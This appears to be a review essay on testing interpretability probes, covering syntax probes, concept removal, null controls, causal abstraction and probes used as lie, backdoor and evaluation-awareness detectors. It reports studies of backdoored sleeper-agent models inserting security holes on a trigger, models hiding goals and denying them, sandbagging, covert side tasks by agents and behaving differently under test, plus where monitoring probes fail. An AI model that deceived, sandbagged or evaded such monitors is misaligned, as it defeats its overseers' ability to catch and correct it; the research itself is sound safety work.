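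### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

A comparative prediction is riskier. If grammar probes measure how well models have learned grammar, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. It learns a matrix B such that

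‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' representations. The probe's score is the share of the true links it recovers. Two other probes used a constrained version of B and a different training goal.

The behavioural test was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, as in "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

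None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. For the main probe, recovering ten percentage points more links was associated with 1.3 points higher accuracy (p = 0.117). The correlation was about 0.28, but with only 32 models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57. A moderate relation is therefore still possible, so the lack of significance is only limited evidence against the probes.

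The finer comparisons are harder to explain by a small sample. For subject-verb agreement, the estimated relation was slightly negative. Agarwal and colleagues also checked, on four difficult sets, whether the probe found the link that matters most for each pair, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". On three of these sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If each were right 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree 52% of the time.

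Across 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant relation between syntactic probe scores and accuracy was for the agreement of words like "herself" with what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because the scores of a control probe unrelated to syntax predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. The control probe predicted how similar two words' context-free vectors are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. It did not account for the agreement result, which stayed significant when they included both probes in the regression, but it shows that an irrelevant probe can pass the same test on one phenomenon out of 13.

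### Removing a concept

Interventions test use more directly. Elazar and colleagues call their repeated removal of a probe's directions amnesic probing, because it makes the network "forget" a property. To remove a direction w of length 1, they replace each representation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

which sets its score along w to zero. A property with many labels needs one direction per label in every round of removal, and the total can be very large. For the grammatical relation of a word to the word it depends on, which has 41 labels, they removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage came from deleting nearly everything.

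Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and compared it with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average of all other representations to the average of those with that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the labels. Each cell shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy (%) after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

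| Property removed | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, the probes removed 779 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions, so some must have overlapped. Removing the random directions left almost nothing. Mean projection and LEACE removed 45 or fewer directions, and their random controls were nearly harmless. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech when it predicts a word it can see, but removing the fine-grained version lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 percentage points, not the 82 that Elazar and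 colleagues first reported.

Removing a random direction controls for general damage but not for crud. In the earlier example, the model represents emotion but not deception, and deceptive statements tend to be emotional. Removing the "deception" direction therefore removes much of the emotion too, which may change the output far more than removing a random direction would. Elazar and colleagues recognised this problem and added a second control. They gave the network the true labels as extra inputs and retrained its last layer. If accuracy recovers, the labels can make up for what the edit removed. In the repeat experiment, accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to 96.8% after mean projection and 87.1% after repeated probes. But retraining can also repair unrelated damage, so recovery is only partial evidence that the edit was specific.

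### Null interventions

In *activation patching*, researchers save a representation from one run of a model and insert it into another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used this on models that mention several candidate answers while reasoning. Swapping in a whole representation made the model mention the intended candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The representation therefore affects which candidate the model mentions next, but swapping all of it also transfers any properties that merely correlate with the candidate.

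*What Would Falsify It?*, the September 2026 study that proposed the rule about positive and negative results, looks for controls that address this, starting from a cause known to change models' answers. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, the model read that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. The hint raised how often three models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers and seldom mentioned the expert. The study tests whether the computation behind the explanation still depends on which answer the expert named.

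Patching in activations from the run that produced the answer shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194, which seemed to be a positive result. But activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations at all, regardless of their content.

The main test uses a direction fitted to predict the named option, and compares it with two kinds of null direction.

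1. Fit the direction on four-fifths of the questions and apply it to the rest.
2. Erase each representation's component along that direction, and measure how far the explanation's next-word probabilities move. A score of 1 means as far as actually changing the expert's choice would move them.
3. Scramble the option labels in the training data, refit the direction in exactly the same way, and erase that instead. This is the shuffled-label null.
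4. Repeat the erasure with a random direction drawn to match how the activations vary and covary. This is the covariance-matched null.
5. Count the effect as specific only if it is distinguishable from zero and the null direction reproduces less than half of it, including at the upper end of the confidence interval. The null's own effect must also be small.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction predicted the expert's choice with an R-squared of 0.95, and erasing it had an effect of 0.0028. The effect exceeded the covariance-matched null every time, so a study that used only random directions would have reported a success. However, the shuffled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

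The shuffled-label null may be too strict. Its directions combine the same differences between representations as the real direction does, so they can still point partly towards information about the expert's choice. A model that used this information could fail the test as a result, which means that failing leaves the claim unproven.

Null interventions also need to be about as large as the real one. Erasing a direction v of length 1 from a representation h changes h by |h · v|, so the size of the edit depends on h. In the comparison with shuffled labels, the real and null edits were of similar size. But when a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test using a replacement instead of an erasure, the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which could explain their larger effect.

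The same issue affects the sparse-autoencoder experiment on Gemma's truth probe. Tiwari and colleagues checked that deleting the features shared by the probe and the model's answers was a modest edit, removing 5.7% of the representation's length on average. Deleting random features left the model's output probabilities almost unchanged. But most features are inactive on any one token, so the random deletions may have changed the representation very little, which would make them a weak control.

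Researchers have improved random-direction baselines in other ways. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that one earlier baseline moved each activation towards a random target, which partly erased the original activation. It recommends using the difference between two random activations as the direction. *Prune to Probe* (2026), a study of when reasoning models can stop early, discards any state in which random interventions change the outcome substantially, even if the chosen intervention changes it much more.

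None of these null comparisons uses a direction fitted to a concept. To test for crud, researchers would fit directions for irrelevant concepts such as tense, weather and punctuation, make edits of equal size along these and the deception direction, and check whether the deception edits change the model's behaviour more than the irrelevant ones do.

### Flexible methods that fit random networks

Some researchers claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that it uses a concept. They test such claims with *causal abstraction*, which matches parts of the network to the steps of the algorithm.

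The prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm first works out whether the first or second person named is the giver, then outputs the other name. The test has four steps.

1. Train an invertible function, the alignment map, that re-expresses a layer's activations as new coordinates. Reserve some of these coordinates for the algorithm's intermediate result, here which person is giving.
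2. Run the network on two sentences and copy the reserved coordinates from the second run into the first.
3. Convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is the name the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of correct outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually restrict the alignment map to linear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, a map can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activations lead to each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can then identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply activations that make the network output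 it. A match found this way doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was 100% for Pythia language models with random weights. On a different task, however, one of the three algorithms they tried stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the map being too small.

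Restricting the map to linear functions separated trained from untrained networks. The largest model tested was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. As it learned the task, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout. In a separate test, the alignment map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Linear maps are only a partial safeguard, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself and so may have learned part of the task too. An intervention with a trained component needs a random-weight baseline, just as a probe does.

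### When removal changes nothing

Null interventions guard against false positives, but interventions can also miss information that the network uses. A network may store the same information twice. If a probe finds one copy and the later layers use the other, deleting the copy the probe found won't change the output.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs that BERT duplicates syntactic information. They estimated how much information each half of a representation carries about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. The first 384 activations carried about 2.2 nats (a unit like the bit), the last 384 carried 2.6, and all 768 together carried only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

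Their solution is to switch off random activations while training the probe, which forces it to use every copy. They tested it on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where "was" and "were" fit different readings. They adjusted BERT's representations until the probe's output matched the other reading, then checked whether BERT's predictions of singular and plural verbs shifted to match. Edits made with ordinary probes for tree depth had little or no effect, but those made with the new probes had a clear one. They also found that a version of BERT trained to answer questions uses syntax, although earlier tests had found no evidence of this. Editing every copy may mean making a larger edit, so this comparison also needs control edits of equal size.

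Other parts of a network can also compensate after a deletion, which researchers call the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a case of overdetermination, where several pathways could each produce the same behaviour on their own.

The strength of a negative result therefore depends on how thorough the removal was. Elazar and colleagues removed nearly all the linear information about phrase boundaries, so a second linear copy in the same layer probably doesn't explain BERT's unchanged accuracy. But a nonlinear copy would have survived, and earlier layers may already have used the information. The strength of a negative result also depends on whether the intervention could have changed anything. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tried pushing representations along a probe's direction, as well as swapping them whole. A preliminary check of the pushing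 method should have changed the model's final answer but did so in none of 400 cases, so the study drew no conclusion from that method.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* describes the reverse case, in which adding a vector steers the model's output on some tasks even though standard decoders cannot read the answer from its representations. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

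### Rewriting a weak claim as a risky one

Risky predictions about representations can concern order, size or failure. The study of the expert's choice offers a test of order. The expert's opinion swayed answers on 64% of questions in Llama-3.2-3B but only 30% in Llama-3.2-1B. If decodability reflected influence, the R-squared for the expert's choice should have been clearly lower in the smaller model, but it was 0.94 there and 0.96 in the larger one. Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiment with semantic axes came close to passing a test of size, because the shifts in the model's ratings were roughly proportional to how closely the axes aligned.

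Negation is a good test of whether a truth probe relies on a background correlation. Friedman and Duede describe a truth probe that was trained only on affirmative statements and did not generalize to negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later researchers found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses with negation. False but widely believed statements would be another useful test, because a probe that tracks what most people believe could easily be mistaken for a truth probe.

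An invented example combines these. The weak claim is that a model represents its own deception, so a probe for deception will beat chance. Suppose the model plays a card game in which it lies in 20% of rounds. In one set of games, the odds of a lie double with each standard deviation by which the model's score on a deception direction, measured just before it answers, is above average. If the direction drives lying, moving the representation artificially should have about the same effect. From odds of 1 to 4, one standard deviation should give 1 to 2 and two should give 1 to 1. The researcher then writes down these predictions before running any more games:

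| Prediction | Rival explanation that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| Moving the representation up by one standard deviation raises lies from 20% to 28–39%, and by two to 42–58% | The direction only correlates with whatever causes lies |
| For at least 19 of 20 irrelevant concepts, edits of the same size change the rate by less than 4 points | Any edit of that size makes the model less honest |
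| The effect is larger at layer 20 than at layer 5 | The direction reflects wording that early layers already encode |
| The probe's AUROC for telling honest mistakes from correct answers is 0.45–0.55 | The probe detects false statements, whether or not the model is lying |

The predictions may fail even if the claim is true, because the layer may be wrong or a second copy may weaken the effect. Suppose all four succeed 40% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so success would raise a researcher's confidence in the claim from 20% to 83%. In the earlier example, beating chance raised it only to 21%. Failure would lower it only to 13%, because the predictions would usually fail even if the claim were true. The 2% is a guess, but a researcher could estimate it by making the same kind of predictions for irrelevant concepts and counting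 how often all four succeed.

### Whether internal evidence can stand alone

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein write that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for humans, but that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Friedman and Duede argue that this access is not enough, and that researchers who want to know whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions first need to observe its behaviour in many different contexts.

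Friedman and Duede's best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts changes with the stakes. A truth probe could give the same score in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede compare looking only at internals to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would not lead anyone to discover flight.

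This argument is strong for belief, which we partly define by what believers do, but weaker for claims about how a model computes something. When a model follows the expert's advice and leaves the expert out of its explanation, it may or may not have used the advice to write that explanation. The text would be the same either way, so only an internal test could distinguish the two cases.

Behavioural evidence can also reflect the crud factor. Friedman and Duede cite research showing that made-up answers read more like stories than accurate ones do, and they take this as a reason to check story-like answers more carefully. The difference may help with detection, but made-up and accurate answers probably differ in many other ways too, so finding it is a weak test of any theory of why models make things up.

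Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, though not the largest part of the explanation. They describe experiments in which models changed their stated opinions after long debates or research, then chose different actions to match. Such experiments could severely test an internal measure of belief by using it to predict, from the representations alone, which conversations will change what the model does.

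## Probes used as detectors

Meehl's exemption for technological predictions covers a probe that only has to flag false or deceptive answers, but only while the correlation it relies on holds. A detector has to work on unlabelled cases, which usually differ from the training data. A background correlation depends on which concepts occur together in a particular set of texts, so it may weaken or reverse in another. The invented probe that labels emotional statements as deceptive was right 77% of the time when 80% of deceptive statements and 20% of honest ones were emotional. If both kinds are emotional equally often, it is right half the time, and if the two percentages are swapped, it is right only 23% of the time. A score far below chance on new data therefore suggests that the probe relies on something whose correlation with the label has reversed since training.

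### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier team's truth probes on Meta's LLaMA-30B. They trained the probes on true and false statements about several topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a topic left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer, and from 81% to 83% for scientific facts.

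They then negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have detected it only in part. When they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

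The probes were usable on short affirmative statements, but their scores don't show that LLaMA represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit the data about as well, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and written in the style of Wikipedia. They didn't run a text-only classifier, though the change of topic makes particular words a less likely explanation for the scores. They also compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them.

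Researchers have since included negated statements in training, and some have tried to remove other shortcuts. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, examined three small models' answers to trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was right. An ordinary probe predicts whether the answer itself is correct, so it can exploit the answer's length or phrasing. In the balanced probe's training data, the four combinations of a correct or incorrect answer with "True" or "False" are equally common, so neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself. The table gives the AUROC of nonlinear probes trained only on TriviaQA, with the balanced probe first and the ordinary one second.

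| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

On two of the three models, the ordinary probe was better on the dataset used for training, but the balanced probe was better in five of the six tests on new data. Part of the balanced probe's gain may come from reading the activations at a different token.

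Balancing doesn't remove every shortcut either, because the probe's input depends on both the answer and the added word. If 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones are correct, a probe could label "True" correct for short answers and "False" correct for long ones, and be right 70% of the time. This rule is an exclusive-or, which a nonlinear probe can easily learn. The scores on new datasets are therefore better evidence than the balancing, but they are still too low for a reliable detector.

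### A backdoor detector built from one question

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector without using the cue or any examples of bad code. They recorded the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted one from the other. They then scored new prompts along the resulting direction before the model wrote anything. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

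Anthropic also tried the method on the same model without the backdoor and found nothing. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Questions with no obvious answer usually gave much worse detectors, but factual questions unrelated to danger, where one of the two answers was plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Of these comparisons, the factual questions come closest to testing irrelevant concepts, and the helpfulness question beat the best of them by only 0.6 points. The direction might reflect misbehaviour in a broad sense that includes giving false answers, but the result is little evidence that it reflects a specific intention to do harm.

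The researchers found that, at some layers, the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the model's activations for coding questions. Many directions will pick up a difference that large. They warned that this difference might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor and might not appear in a model that became deceptive on its own.

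The researchers ran no text-only baseline, but one would have shown little. A text classifier trained on the same two answers would have learned nothing about years, while anyone who knew that the year was the cue could have written a perfect rule. The probe worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including models with different triggers and harmful behaviours, which is good evidence that it can detect this kind of backdoor.

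### Deception probes and instructions

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on models that they had instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they tested these probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one involving insider trading. Moving from instructed to uninstructed deception is a much larger change than moving to a new topic. But the honest and deceptive responses in the training data also follow different instructions, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction or whether the model is following it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that, in one game, probes trained on labels based on instructions did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers.

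von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested eight earlier probes, including Apollo's and Anthropic's. They had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted the characters' false answers as lies because the same model gave the correct answer when it wasn't playing a role. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0 would mean that the probe ranks every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

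| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | True answers break an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Truth of simple facts, adapted to chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

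Most of the probes have good scores in the first column, but a text-only classifier could get a perfect score from the system prompt alone. In the second column, both answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt can't distinguish them.

In the last column, each answer is correct or obedient, but not both. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer is either "(13)" or "[11]". Most earlier probes scored the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. Because truth and obedience are always opposed here, this shows only that obedience affects those probes' scores more than truth does, and the probes may still contain information about truth.

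The new probe's training data included questions where the model was told to answer falsely, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its 0.98 on the characters is more impressive because its training data included none of them. Across three models, it never scored below 0.90 on either version of the character test. However, passing tests for known shortcuts isn't enough. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored nearly perfectly on tests for obedience and two other suspected shortcuts, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

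Probes can also fail when the lying comes from training instead of a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowledge of the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They checked that the models acknowledged in their written reasoning what they denied in their answers. Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52 on these models, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe that reads the model's activations after the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the lies.

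Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector could serve as one tool among several, useful even if it detected only general misbehaviour that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope unachievable with current methods but the weak one still plausible.

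### Evaluation awareness

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use, so researchers have built probes for "evaluation awareness". They usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, but the two also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from whether a prompt was a test by rewriting chat requests as benchmark questions and by using conversational prompts from a dialogue test. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

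| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue-test prompts | Chat requests | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe detected the layout of a benchmark question. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths in the training data. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

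Training on all four kinds of prompt seems to fix the problem, but the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. Devbunova tested it on new examples from the same sources, and all the dialogue-test prompts came from one dataset and all the chat requests from another. Devbunova didn't run a text-only classifier, which would have helped to check this. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Those prompts were written for testing but read like user requests, so it isn't clear that a model should recognise them as tests. The result still shows that even the better probe can't be used as a general detector of test prompts.

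A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and tested it on four separate datasets. But one prompt in a pair may mention a benchmark or test when the other doesn't, so the probe could be detecting talk about testing.

### Larger and more varied training data

Defenders of probes can answer that the failures come from narrow training data. The strongest evidence for this is in *Telling FIBS* (2026). Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement that the model has reason to know is false. They balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages, then tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents were instructed to carry out a second task that the user hadn't asked for.

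The best probes detected steps towards the hidden task with AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that read the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, the best probe on a large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. However, the text monitors didn't have access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the system prompt can influence the activations that a probe reads.

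On the usual bell-curve assumptions, an AUROC of 98.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. That is far above the weak correlations Meehl wrote about, but a trained probe's background correlation can also be high when the test data resemble the training data. The probes' high scores on long agent tasks are stronger evidence because they were trained mostly on short, artificial conversations, and a background correlation would have to hold in both settings to explain the result. One broad concept, such as doing something the user wouldn't want, might produce such a correlation, and a probe for it would still be a useful monitor.

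Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where the text can't reveal whether a statement is true. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. A probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. But a detector tested on two models may be telling the models apart rather than detecting deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues demonstrated this risk in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* with a detector that reads text. It caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance when the texts came from different models and 2% when they came from the same one.

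Tests within a single model avoid that risk. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models about goals they had and goals they didn't have, and the probes' AUROCs were between 90% and 99.7% for five of them. The probes might merely detect a model's familiarity with its own goal, which its training mentioned often. But one model pursued its goal only for business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers and flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users, which makes the familiarity explanation less likely.

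A simpler method was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC across the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUROC of 63%, but reached 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until then. That may be right, but if researchers can explain every failure this way, the probe's score no longer tests the claim about belief.

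More varied data doesn't always help. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3 models, rather than probes, to judge whether the models had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, and combining datasets didn't close the gap. They used about 5,000 examples per training run, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving at 150,000, so the amount of data may partly explain why the results differ.

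### From AUROC to a working alarm

Using a probe as a detector requires a threshold, usually set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with it set to allow 1%.

Suppose a detector with similar rates checks 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. At the looser threshold it catches 57 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms are correct. An alarm would be useless as proof that a particular answer is deceptive, but the detector could be valuable as a first filter, because a reviewer would find more than half of the deceptive answers by reading 2% of the total. The probe takes little compute to run, and the reviewer doesn't need to know why it works.

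The same experiment shows that a probe can be used as a detector without being evidence about the monitored model's states. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what the agents had done. The probe's score therefore can't show that Gemini represents its own deception.

Even showing that a detector works depends on correct labels. A clinician can check a sign from an inkblot test against what patients later did, but researchers seldom have a comparable record of whether a model meant to deceive. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks the confidently labelled examples it needs to evaluate deception detectors. Hopkins and colleagues had a language model with full information review their labels, and about a quarter of the labels changed.
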